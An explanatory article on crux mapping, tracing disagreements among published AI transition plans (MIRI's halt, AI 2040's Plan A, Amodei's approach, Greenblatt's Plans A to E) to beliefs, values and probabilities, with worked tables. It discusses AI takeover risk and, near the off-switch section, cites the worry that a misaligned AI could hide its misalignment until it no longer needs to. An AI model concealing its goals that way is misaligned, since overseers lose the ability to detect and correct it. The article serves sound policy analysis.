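# Crux mapping: tracing disagreements between AI transition plans to underlying beliefs

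## What is a crux, and what is a map of cruxes supposed to explain?

Crux mapping is the practice of tracing a disagreement about what to do back to the beliefs that produce it. In writing on artificial intelligence, it is usually applied to transition plans, which are published proposals for how the world, a state or a company should handle the arrival of AI far more capable than people. The people who write these plans have access to the same research and AI models, and many know one another, but they recommend conflicting actions. Some want a worldwide halt, while others want little more than the regulation governments already apply to powerful technologies. A crux map is any table, diagram or list that traces these differences to a few beliefs on which the writers disagree.

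### Four plans and their vocabulary

Most of the plans respond to the prospect of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Whether such a system would be safe depends largely on alignment, which means making an AI pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Developers produce a modern model's behaviour by running a training process that sets hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, rather than by writing it line by line. Nobody can yet install a goal by editing those weights.

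Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI's researchers write that they expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. Scher and colleagues want a halt, which might last decades. Their draft agreement, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains in plain language, would bind the United States and China first and other states later. It would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps used to make a model), less than a tenth of what OpenAI's GPT-4 took. It would also restrict research into better algorithms.

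A second group wants to slow down without stopping. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 under the name Plan A, recommends its year-by-year scenario, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls this policy a "verified slowdown" (Axios, *First look*, 2026). In the scenario, companies in many countries keep developing AI, but in data centres that both governments can inspect and under a capability ceiling that the two governments raise together.

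Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argues for careful development by a leading company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company adopts responsible practices and competition for staff and customers pushes its rivals to copy them. He has recently moved some way towards the slowdown camp, calling in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for capabilities to improve more slowly, though he still rejects a stop or a pause.

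The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write AI as Normal Technology, would have societies treat AI like other general-purpose technologies. They favour resilience, meaning institutions that can react quickly to unforeseen harms, and would focus most effort on the stage where people use AI. They consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition.

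Two other terms, timelines and takeoff, recur throughout these disagreements. Timelines are beliefs about when AI will reach a given level of capability. In *The Problem*, MIRI's researchers would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, and people mostly disagree about how fast it will be. A fast takeoff would probably come from AI systems taking over AI research and speeding up work on their successors. Scher and colleagues think this loop could produce superintelligence within months or a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoff. They expect AI to affect society slowly however quickly its capabilities grow, because people and organisations have to change their habits, and sometimes their laws, before a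 technology has much effect.

These differences also affect what counts as evidence. After OpenAI released GPT-5, some readers who found the model disappointing moved towards Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Narayanan and Kapoor told them that they had possibly misunderstood the view, since a weak release should not make anyone more sympathetic to it and a breakthrough the next day should not make anyone less so. The philosophical text *Uncovering the Roots of Disagreement* treats this as a common pattern, in which two equally informed people may disagree about a proposition because they disagree about which evidence is relevant to it. It adds that each may reasonably regard the other as rational. Some philosophers reject this because they think a body of evidence permits at most one rational attitude to a proposition.

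### Cruxes and double cruxes

A crux is a belief that, if changed, would change a person's conclusion. Many real disagreements are not about cruxes. Narayanan and Kapoor think that researchers are nowhere near recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, while Scher and colleagues cite experts whose median dates for the automation of AI research range from 2028 to 2033. But the timing is not a crux for Narayanan and Kapoor, because they argue that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence anyway. They argue that the bottlenecks lie outside the AI system and that a better technical design cannot remove them.

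The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques in workshops, turned this idea into a conversation method called "double crux", which it published in 2016. Suppose two people disagree about a statement A, such as "middle school students should wear uniforms". They look for a second statement B that they also disagree about, where the person who accepts A would drop it on learning that B is false, and the person who rejects A would accept it on learning that B is true. CFAR's example of B is that uniforms soften class distinctions, because rich and poor students can no longer judge one another by their clothes. Once the two people find such a B, they agree that A is true if B is true and false if B is false. They still disagree about B, but evidence might settle that question.

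The pair first pick a disagreement and restate it in terms of specific actions or test cases. They look for their own cruxes separately and compare lists. Then they imagine B turning out true and then false, to check that their view of A would change. If B is still too vague to investigate, they repeat the process with B in place of A.

Sometimes no single belief B is a crux. CFAR allows for a person with eight "co-cruxes", any five of which are enough to support the conclusion. Someone who holds all eight can give up any three and still reach the same conclusion, so none of the eight is a crux in the strict sense. One or two beliefs may therefore not be enough to explain a whole plan. The evidence that the technique works is also thin. In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Duncan Sabien reports some preliminary success but says the method has yet to be formally studied.

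Plan authors occasionally state a crux in print. Amodei believes that it is possible to build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. The pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, calls that strategy deeply flawed but grants that it might be optimal if the risk of misalignment were negligible. The difficulty of alignment therefore looks much like a double crux between them.

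The fit is worse for MIRI. Scher and colleagues argue for a halt mainly because of alignment, but they add that even if someone solved alignment quickly, world leaders would probably want years to deal with concentrated power, misuse and mass unemployment. Good news about alignment might therefore shorten the halt they propose without removing the case for one.

### A plan as the best available bet

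The search for cruxes assumes something about how a person arrives at a plan. The natural way to write the assumption down is the standard model of rational choice from decision theory, in which a plan is the action with the highest expected value:

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a\in A}\;\sum_{s}P(s)\sum_{o}P(o\mid s,a)\,U(o)$$

Here *A* is the set of actions the author considers available, and *a\** is the one the author recommends. *P(s)* is the probability the author gives to a state of the world *s*, such as "alignment is hard and takeoff is fast". *P(o | s, a)* is the probability that action *a* leads to outcome *o* in that state. *U(o)* is how good or bad the author judges that outcome to be. For each action, the author multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the action with the largest total.

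A crux map that lists only beliefs about the world, such as how hard alignment is or when superintelligence will arrive, covers *P(s)*. It leaves out the other three terms, and a difference in any of them can reverse the recommendation.

Suppose two people agree that building superintelligence now has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, which has value 0, and otherwise turns out well, which has value 1. Building is then worth 0.9 to both of them, but they can still disagree about whether to build if they value a lasting halt differently. One should halt if she values it at 0.95, because it only postpones the benefits, while the other should build if he values it at 0.8, perhaps because people will die of diseases that AI could have cured.

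Suppose that the halt may collapse, and that a careless developer then builds superintelligence with a 20% chance of catastrophe. For the person who values a lasting halt at 0.95, an attempted halt is worth 0.95*q* + 0.8(1 − *q*), where *q* is the chance that it holds. This exceeds 0.9 only if *q* is above two thirds. So two people who agree about the danger of AI and the value of each outcome can still favor different plans because they disagree about whether a treaty would last.

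The published plans differ in these places too. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry adopts strict measures against risks hundreds of times less likely. That is largely a value judgement, and lowering their estimate of the risk from 90% to 10% would not change their plan. They also report that Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25%. Judged by that number alone, he was already in the range where they would halt.

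Amodei and Plan A disagree in large part about the effect of each action. Amodei rejects the view that AI development is a roll of dice with fixed odds, and thinks that the right choices can make the risks very small. Eli Lifland, a Plan A author, identifies the same disagreement in his response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland believes that making the risks very small requires many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so an international deal is probably necessary. One of Amodei's proposals is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a much more capable new model to improve its successors. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

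The length of Plan A's delay also depends on beliefs about effects. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why the delay isn't longer. Treaties decay, each side might hide about 1.5% of its chips and use them to gain a decisive advantage after something over a decade, and better chips and algorithms will eventually let small laboratories do what now takes a huge data centre. MIRI's team knows these dangers but still prepares for a longer halt, with restrictions on research to slow algorithmic progress. The two plans are closer than their names suggest. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, someone replying for the authors describes the longer shutdown, which *AI 2040* includes among its alternatives, as a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A.

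The set of available actions is a separate problem, because authors use different rules for what to include in it. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but only "undesirable" concerns its merits. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the Plan A authors, told Axios that it is worth recommending what would actually be good even to an audience that probably won't listen. Lifland's preference depends on which options are available. Lifland would first pause and try hard to reach a deal with China, and would fall back on developing as slowly as the United States can without losing only if China seems determined to race. A reader who saw only the fallback might think Lifland opposes a pause.

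Sabien's handbook chapter shows how easy it is to overlook these other terms. He argues that if two moral, intelligent people capable of mature reasoning disagree, they must have different underlying beliefs, since otherwise they would already agree. This follows only if moral people also rank outcomes the same way and choose from the same options. Elsewhere in the chapter, he counts principles about what is right or good among the things that support a conclusion, so double crux can uncover differences in values, but a map limited to beliefs about the state of the world cannot.

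### Two claims to test

*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, plainly states the thesis behind crux mapping, which is that people who want to stop the race to superintelligence and people who want to make it go well are "all fighting for the same thing here and only have different beliefs". The idea that a short map can explain the plans combines two separate claims.

One claim behind a map of cruxes is that a few beliefs separate the camps, and that their many other disagreements either follow from these or don't matter. If so, people who draw up maps independently should produce similar short lists. The discussion under the post gives some reason to doubt this. One participant tried to explain why informed people remain unpersuaded by the case for stopping, and came up with nine considerations. They range from the speed of takeoff to the bureaucracy that a pause would create,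 and one of them, whether an AI successor to humanity would have moral value, is partly a question of values.

The other claim is that these beliefs cause the difference in plans. A strong correlation would not establish this, since a person may choose a plan first and adopt beliefs that support it afterwards. The post makes an exception for people it describes as driven by status and rationalising their wish to build superintelligence first, and a commenter adds other motives, namely the desire for wealth, importance and some control over events. Different beliefs also do not always produce different plans. Narayanan and Kapoor share few premises with the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, but have worked with them on a joint statement of common ground.

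Evidence that a supposed crux causes someone to favor a plan would have to come from seeing their plan change when they revise the crux. People's own reports of their cruxes are only predictions that this would happen, and Sabien allows that they can be wrong. Two people may conclusively settle B, the supposed crux, and one of them may then find that their belief in A has not changed.

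## How do scenario tables tie beliefs to plans?

Someone who thinks the right plan depends on facts nobody knows yet can make a conditional strategy table, which gives the recommended plan for each possible state of the world. Its author first picks the features of the world that determine which strategies are suitable, such as the difficulty of alignment and the durability of an international halt. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, calls these features strategic parameters. The author then gives each parameter a few values, such as "hard" and "easy", and chooses a strategy for every combination.

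### A worked example

In an invented table with those two parameters, proceeding to superintelligence carries a 60% risk of catastrophe if alignment is hard and a 5% risk if it is easy. A halt that holds gives researchers time to work on alignment, which cuts the 60% risk to 20% but leaves the 5% risk unchanged. A halt that collapses changes neither risk. Any attempt at a halt also carries a penalty, *c*, because it delays the benefits of AI and takes effort to enforce. Setting *c* at 0.04 makes that penalty equal to four percentage points of risk.

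| State of the world | Loss from proceeding | Loss from attempting a halt | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment hard, halt would hold | 0.60 | 0.24 | Halt |
| Alignment hard, halt would collapse | 0.60 | 0.64 | Proceed |
| Alignment easy, halt would hold | 0.05 | 0.09 | Proceed |
| Alignment easy, halt would collapse | 0.05 | 0.09 | Proceed |

The table doesn't recommend anything until its reader decides how likely each row is. Let *p* be the probability that alignment is hard and *q* the probability that a halt would hold, and assume that the two are independent. The expected loss from proceeding is 0.60*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*). The expected loss from attempting a halt is *p*[0.20*q* + 0.60(1 − *q*)] + 0.05(1 − *p*) + *c*. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 0.40*pq* − *c*, so a halt is worth attempting when

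$$p>\frac{c}{0.40\,q}$$

With *c* at 0.04 and a halt that is certain to hold, the threshold is 10%. If the halt has only a 25% chance of holding, the threshold rises to 40%. A 30% chance that alignment is hard would therefore justify attempting a halt for someone who trusts the treaty, but not for someone who gives it a 25% chance of holding. If *q* is below 10%, the threshold exceeds 100%, and the difficulty of alignment isn't a crux because no answer to it would make a halt worth attempting.

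Adopting the plan that is best in the most likely row is also a mistake. Suppose *p* is 50% and *q* is 25%. A halt is then the best plan in only one row, which has a 12.5% chance of being true, but it is still narrowly worth attempting. It gains 36 points in that row and loses four in each of the others, so on average it gains 4.5 points and loses 3.5.

The example favours halts in one respect, because it assumes that a failed halt does no harm beyond its cost. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo worries that chips would pile up during a slowdown, so if the deal broke down the race might resume with ten or a hundred times as much computing power. If a collapse raised the 60% risk to 70%, a halt with a one in four chance of holding would not be worth attempting, however hard alignment was. To address this danger, Plan A proposes destroying the new data centres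 if the deal fails.

### Collapsing the table

Two yes-or-no parameters give four rows, but ten give 1,024. That is too many strategies for anyone to work out or read, so authors collapse the table into fewer rows.

A scenario table can tie beliefs to plans using a single parameter. *Different senses of alignment by default* ranks several views of how hard alignment is and attaches a policy implication to each. Its fourth level, "tractable alignment", is the view that alignment will not solve itself, but that focused research, plausible policies and concerned staff at AI companies can prevent a catastrophe. This view implies active intervention, including more research funding, regulation of the most advanced AI and changes to liability law. *Advanced AI*, from the think tank CFG, builds five scenarios from two parameters, one of which is whether automated AI research leads to rapid growth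 in capabilities. CFG started with a systematic approach, then settled the content through its own team's assessment and feedback from outside experts.

Collapsing a table requires judgements about which parameters matter, and readers may disagree with them. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement calls it an important crux whether a small laboratory could find a way to build superintelligence without massive computing power. Someone who expects this will have little faith in any plan that relies on monitoring large data centres. If a table's rows differ only in how long governments slow those data centres down, none of them represents that expectation.

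### Greenblatt's Plans A to E

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses a single parameter, political will. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes five levels of it, each giving developers a different amount of time to spend on safety.

Plan A needs strong international cooperation and allows about ten years of heavy investment in safety, with a slow, controlled takeoff. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for focused safety work. In Plan C, the leading company is only two to nine months ahead. It uses that time to work on misalignment, then hands over to AI systems quickly, perhaps in a "janky" way. In Plan D, a small team inside a company has limited computing power. It tries to get as much safety research as it can out of AI systems and to prepare for a plausibly safe handover.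 *The current bottleneck is political will*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Plan D as roughly today's world, with maybe ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place. In Plan E, there is almost no effort at all, and the priority is to create some political will.

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. An employee of an AI company who thinks the world is in Plan D can use the table to look up what to work on.

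Greenblatt's table explains much less about why authors disagree. The rows differ in how much governments and companies are willing to do, while Greenblatt's beliefs about alignment stay the same. MIRI's researchers, who expect extinction from anything like present methods, would presumably put the risk much higher for Plan C, where a company has a few months. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject the idea of superintelligence, would presumably put it low in every row. All of them could accept the five rows as a fair list of what might happen politically and still disagree about which to aim for. To show the source of that disagreement, the table would need a second parameter for the difficulty of alignment, or a separate column for each author.

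Political will is also an unusual parameter because the table's readers can change it. *The current bottleneck is political will* cites Greenblatt's numbers as a measure of the benefit of more political will. Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. The numbers are compatible with both priorities. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers the overall risk by 0.38 points. If Plan D has a 40% chance of happening, research that cuts its risk from 45% to 44% lowers the overall risk by about as much, 0.4 points. The choice depends on which is easier to achieve, and the table doesn't cover that.

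### The alternatives in AI 2040

*AI 2040*, which Greenblatt co-wrote, uses the same letters slightly differently. Its rows are choices an American president might make in 2029, and Plan B is now an attempt to sabotage China's AI programme. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide from the Japanese consulting firm TIMEWELL, reports the comparison Lifland wrote to accompany the scenario. The takeoff lengths and the chances of a good result are Lifland's median estimates, assuming the United States attempts each plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range across five of the six authors.

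| Plan | What the United States does | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China and makes AI research transparent | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China's programme and spends the lead on safety | About 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies through regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
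| C | Leaves the leading company to spend part of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Lets companies race, with at least 1% of resources going to safety | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Takeoff here means the period from the first AI that can automate coding to the first that could take over. A longer takeoff leaves more time and resources for safety work. Hamamoto reports that Lifland expects 200 researcher-years of safety work under Plan D and a million under Plan A. The computing power for safety differs even more, by a factor of 200,000. Lifland estimates that these differences only roughly triple the chance of avoiding a takeover. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact estimates, but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

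The individual authors' estimates are more useful for finding cruxes than the medians. For Plan C, Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, the project's lead author, put the risk of takeover at roughly 70%, while Greenblatt puts it at about 20%. For Plan D, estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover range from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Greenblatt). For Plan A, they range only from 70% to 81%. Kokotajlo therefore thinks Plan A is at least 60 points safer than racing, and Greenblatt thinks it is at least 15 points safer. Either gap can justify a slowdown despite its drawbacks, so they agree on the plan even though they disagree widely about the danger of racing. The authors are a selected group, since someone who saw too small a gap to justify Plan A would have been less likely to help write it.

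These numbers are hard to compare across tables. Greenblatt's estimate of takeover risk under Plan A was 7% in October 2025, but the range in *AI 2040* implies at least 19%. Greenblatt may have become more pessimistic, but the definition of Plan A may also have changed. His earlier Plan A assumes ten years and strong cooperation, whereas Lifland's comparison covers better and worse implementations of each plan. Kokotajlo uses another measure in the interview with Rodriguez, giving a roughly 15% chance that Plan A ends in total catastrophe.

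The table leaves out Plan S, the indefinite halt that the authors take seriously as a rival to Plan A. According to Hamamoto, they expect even a well-implemented Plan S to collapse into another race within a decade or so. Alignment researchers would also have less to work with while capabilities stood still, so the new race would begin with less progress on safety. But Plan S is simpler, so inexpert regulators would be less likely to botch it. The authors conclude that the choice between the two plans depends on how durable a deal between the United States and China would be (*q* in the invented example) and how hard alignment is (*p*).

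Supporters of Plan S also disagree with them about what the extra time is good for. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who expects people working on alignment with AI's help to converge on wrong answers. Soares would still not call an attempt at Plan A completely fatal, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, a commenter wants decades in which to make people more intelligent, so that they can solve alignment or find a way around it. The reply on the authors' behalf is that raising the whole world's intelligence that much is very unlikely even within 60 years. This dispute is about how much risk a halt that holds would remove if alignment is hard (40 points in the invented example), and two people who agree on *p* and *q* can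 still disagree about it.

### Barnett and Scher's four scenarios

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI present a table of four scenarios for how governments respond to advanced AI and rate each scenario for four risks. One of these risks is bad lock-in, where the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

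| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

In the first scenario, which they favour, countries build an "off switch" (the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide) and then use it for a long halt. For the halt to be politically and technically feasible, enough countries must agree to it, and governments must be able to monitor chips and restrict some kinds of research.

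In the US National Project, the American government races to superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere. Barnett and Scher list seven problems, any one of which would stop the project from reaching its goals. The American lead may be too small, dangerous capabilities may spread to terrorists, or rivals may respond with sabotage or war. Progress may stall for lack of chips or better methods, and the AI may be misaligned. Even an aligned superintelligence might not overcome nuclear deterrence, or someone might use it to seize power at home.

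In the Light-Touch scenario, private companies are in charge and governments intervene little, which is close to the present situation. For this to end well, alignment has to be relatively easy, and defensive technology has to keep up with offensive technology in every important field. Barnett and Scher doubt both, and cite biological weapons as an example where attack is probably much easier than defence.

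Under Threat of Sabotage, the great powers hold AI back by threatening to wreck one another's projects. Each must be able to see what its rivals are doing and act before any of them can gain a decisive advantage. Security at AI companies has to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough to let rival states in. Even a stable standoff might not prevent a misaligned AI, since countries could still rush ahead for economic reasons.

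The report also has a flowchart of how one scenario can turn into another. A national project might conclude that its strategy is too dangerous and switch to a halt, and a standoff with enough mutual monitoring would resemble an off switch. A table of separate rows doesn't show these routes, although the best choice now may be a step towards another row. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo, for instance, now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. That would mean starting with something like Plan C+ on the way to Plan A. However, Barnett and Scher drew the flowchart on the assumption that the world avoids catastrophe at every step, so it doesn't show how likely each path is to end in disaster.

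The risk ratings are not quite comparable either. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" as a disadvantage of the halt, separately from its low ratings for three of the four risks. Those ratings are for a halt that works, which amounts to setting *q* at 100%.

Barnett and Scher put most of the beliefs behind their ratings in an appendix, which lists about a dozen assumptions they regard as the main cruxes. They say their plans would change if these were substantially wrong. The assumptions include that alignment is hard, that China will respond to American AI development, and that nobody wins a race to superintelligence because the result will probably be misaligned whoever builds it. If each assumption were a yes-or-no question, twelve would produce 4,096 combinations, and the table rates the four scenarios under only one. A reader who thinks alignment is easy has no reason to accept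 the "high" rating for loss of control under Light-Touch, and has to go to the appendix to find the assumption they disagree with.

### Plans that cover many scenarios

If nobody knows which row is true, it may make sense to prepare for several. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for this and calls Barnett and Scher's report the broadest plan yet published. The post recommends that planners cover the main branches of the tree first, because these are the most likely.

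According to the post, the report also shows that a halt depends on the fewest conditions. But the number of conditions is a poor guide to a plan's chance of success, which also depends on how likely each condition is. If a national project has to avoid seven independent failures and has an 80% chance of avoiding each, it succeeds about 21% of the time. If a halt needs only two independent conditions, each with a 30% chance, it succeeds 9% of the time.

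*AI 2040* takes the opposite approach and follows one path in great detail. Hamamoto says it does so because most AI policy proposals stop looking workable once someone tries to write a plausible story in which they succeed. The detail can reveal problems that a broad plan leaves out, such as how inspectors would find chips that smugglers had sold. The drawback is that the plan depends on a long series of events. thezvi quotes the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, who first thought that too many unlikely things had to go right but came to see this as a sign of how hard the problem is. Greenblatt thinks the plan can survive a poor implementation, because verification and strong transparency would achieve a good deal on their own.

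A broad table is most useful when it reveals actions worth taking in many rows. Barnett and Scher point out that keeping model weights secure and limiting the spread of advanced chips would help with both a halt and a national project. Some such actions also have drawbacks. Drawing more AI development into the United States would make it easier for one government to stop that development, but might also speed it up.

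The off switch is their main candidate. They ask governments to preserve the option of halting, and argue that people who doubt the danger of misalignment should want this too, because the same monitoring would help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities. The invented example shows how this option can appeal to people who disagree. If two people give a halt an even chance of holding, and *c* is still 0.04, the threshold for halting is 20%. One thinks there is a 30% chance that alignment is hard and wants to halt now, while the other says 10% and wants to proceed. An off switch that governments use only if they learn that alignment is hard is worth 4.8 points of risk to the first person, compared with 2 points for halting at once. It is worth 1.6 points to the second, compared with zero for proceeding. Both should support the off switch if it costs less than 1.6 points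 to build and maintain.

The calculation assumes that governments find out in time. Barnett and Scher warn that using the off switch too late would mean losing everything. Kokotajlo explains in the interview that the evidence may not arrive, because a misaligned AI that understands its situation could hide its misalignment until it no longer needs to. Anyone who expects this has a reason to halt before the evidence arrives, even with a working off switch.

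## What do diagrams and lists of cruxes show?

Barnett and Scher present their dozen assumptions as a plain list, so a reader can't see how the answer to one question should change the answer to another. A diagram can show this with an arrow between the two. Since 2019, several people have mapped the debates about AI risk by hand. Some drew diagrams, while others wrote lists of anywhere from five items to hundreds.

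### Cottier and Shah's diagram

In *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah (2019) drew a diagram with boxes for hypotheses, arguments, disaster scenarios and research approaches. Each hypothesis is a question, and arrows marked "yes", "no" or "defer" lead from it to whatever that answer supports.

One box contains the question of whether the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks) will behave like a single agent pursuing goals. Answering "yes" supports the fear of a superintelligence that resists correction, and therefore supports research that aims at nearly proof-level assurance of alignment. Answering "no" suggests that many specialised AI services will do the work instead. "Defer" is for people who think the idea of an agent is still too vague for the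 question to have an answer. Cottier and Shah warn that the arrows represent evidence or looser relations between claims, not logical implication.

They worked out their selection criteria only in hindsight. They included an idea if it was closely connected to the problem of AI systems working against humans and had been explained well enough for them to find it plausible. Their personal interests also influenced the selection. They left out timelines, misuse and the ways AI might make a war more likely.

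One commenter pointed out that the diagram also has no box for whether AI researchers will be careful by default. This gap matters more for transition plans. Shah has argued that developers probably will be careful, because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. The commenter suspected that many people at MIRI would disagree, and the person who replied agreed that this was a crux.

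Some arrows are also missing from the diagram. A reader who began rebuilding it in belief-network software in 2021 found no arrow from AI services to the approach of correcting mistakes as they appear, although better tools should make mistakes easier to correct. Someone else had earlier asked about a different arrow and was told that the connection wasn't strong enough to fit the diagram's "clutter budget". A missing arrow may therefore mean that two hypotheses are unrelated, or that their connection was too weak to justify the extra clutter.

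### How arrows turn beliefs into a number

Leaving an arrow out of a probability diagram has a definite effect on the result. In an invented example, there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard and a 50% chance that developers rush deployment. The risk of an AI takeover is 60% if both are true and 10% otherwise.

The calculation starts with "alignment is hard", the box with no arrows leading into it. The next step is to find the probability of rushing if alignment is hard and if it is easy. If no arrow connects the two boxes, the probability of rushing is 50% in both cases. With an arrow, it might be 80% if alignment is hard and 20% if it is easy, perhaps because hard problems take longer to solve than competition allows. The overall chance of rushing is still 50%. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the probability of each combination.

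| State of the world | Takeover risk | Probability without the arrow | Probability with the arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment hard, deployment rushed | 60% | 25% | 40% |
| Alignment hard, deployment not rushed | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| Alignment easy, deployment rushed | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| Alignment easy, deployment not rushed | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| **Total risk** | | **22.5%** | **30%** |

The last step is to multiply each combination's probability by its risk and add up the results. With *H* for hard alignment and *R* for rushed deployment, this comes to

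$$P(\text{takeover})=0.10+0.50\,P(H\text{ and }R)$$

A list of separate cruxes leaves out this dependence. Two people can both write 50% next to each question and still differ by 7.5 percentage points in their estimates of the risk. If both would support a halt if the risk exceeded 25%, one supports it and the other doesn't, and the list doesn't show why. A third person might share Shah's view that danger will make developers careful, and put the chance of rushing at 20% if alignment is hard and 80% if it is easy. That person also writes 50% twice but estimates the risk at 15%.

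The arrow also changes how much a crux matters. Learning that alignment is hard would raise the estimate from 22.5% to 35% without the arrow, but from 30% to 50% with it.

*Discussion*, a chapter of a 2025 thesis by Valentin Meyer, suggests calculating the result under different assumptions when nobody knows how strong a dependence is. In the example, the two answers of 50% are compatible with any risk from 10% to 35%. The strength of the arrow could therefore change the decision of someone who would support a halt above 25%, but not of someone whose threshold is 40%.

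### Modeling Transformative AI Risks

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), which Cottier joined, set out to turn Cottier and Shah's drawing into a model that could do this kind of arithmetic. The model's nodes are hypotheses and cruxes. An arrow from one node to another means that information about the first changes the probability of the second, whether or not the first causes the second. For example, whether advanced AI is an agent affects whether it would try to improve itself, which affects the chance of a fast takeoff, which affects the chance of a catastrophe.

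The team chose its items through a literature review and discussions with experts. According to the summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the items range from analogies and general beliefs about AI to the effects of safety research and the ways people might lose control of AI. The model's outputs are the probabilities of several kinds of failure.

A model this large needs software, and the team planned to use Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, a program draws a random answer for each node, following the arrows, and records whether the run ends in catastrophe. In a thousand runs of the invented example with the arrow, alignment would be hard in about 500, and developers would rush in 400 of those. About 240 of those 400 runs would end in takeover, as would about 60 of the other 600, which gives the same 30%.

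The model lacked the experts' estimates. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* explains that asking experts when human-level AI will arrive is unhelpful if they mean different things by the term or reject the concept. The team had therefore begun with a card-sorting exercise, in which people group the field's terms and explain their groupings, but so far had tried it only among themselves. The paper concedes that the map of concepts might be more valuable than any estimates. The later summary report describes an initial implementation that can take probabilities.

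The elicitation post also distinguishes disagreements about numbers from disagreements about structure. In the invented example, the two people who differ over the arrow disagree about structure, and asking them for more precise probabilities of *H* and *R* wouldn't reveal that disagreement. The team also wanted to include "meta-uncertainties", doubts about the exercise as a whole, such as whether anyone can forecast this far ahead and whether the model has the right structure.

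Filling in such a model takes a lot of work, since a yes-or-no node with eight yes-or-no inputs can need 256 separate probabilities. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) uses language models to extract the structure and the probabilities from written arguments, which cuts weeks of work to minutes. Meyer calls the extraction imperfect and its validation preliminary. Other researchers have used machines to extract arguments from interviews.

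Cottier and Shah's map leads to research approaches, and MTAIR's leads to the probability of disaster. Neither leads to a transition plan. To choose one, the reader still has to supply the rest of the decision formula, including the available actions and the value of each outcome.

### Hundreds of cruxes, or five

Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Crux List* (2023) consists of hundreds of questions rather than a diagram. Narrower questions are nested under broader ones, with a few cross-references but no arrows. Mowshowitz included a question if changing someone's mind about it could plausibly change their estimate of the risk of losing control of AGI, and if he either was very uncertain about it or had seen strong disagreement with his own view.

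The questions in *The Crux List* include whether intelligence gives much of an advantage, how long governments would be willing to shut down the internet, and whether people can know anything about the future. The version on his blog opens with questions of value, such as whether a slow and voluntary human extinction would count as a catastrophe. The LessWrong copy drops most of these, which makes the list look more factual than the version on his blog.

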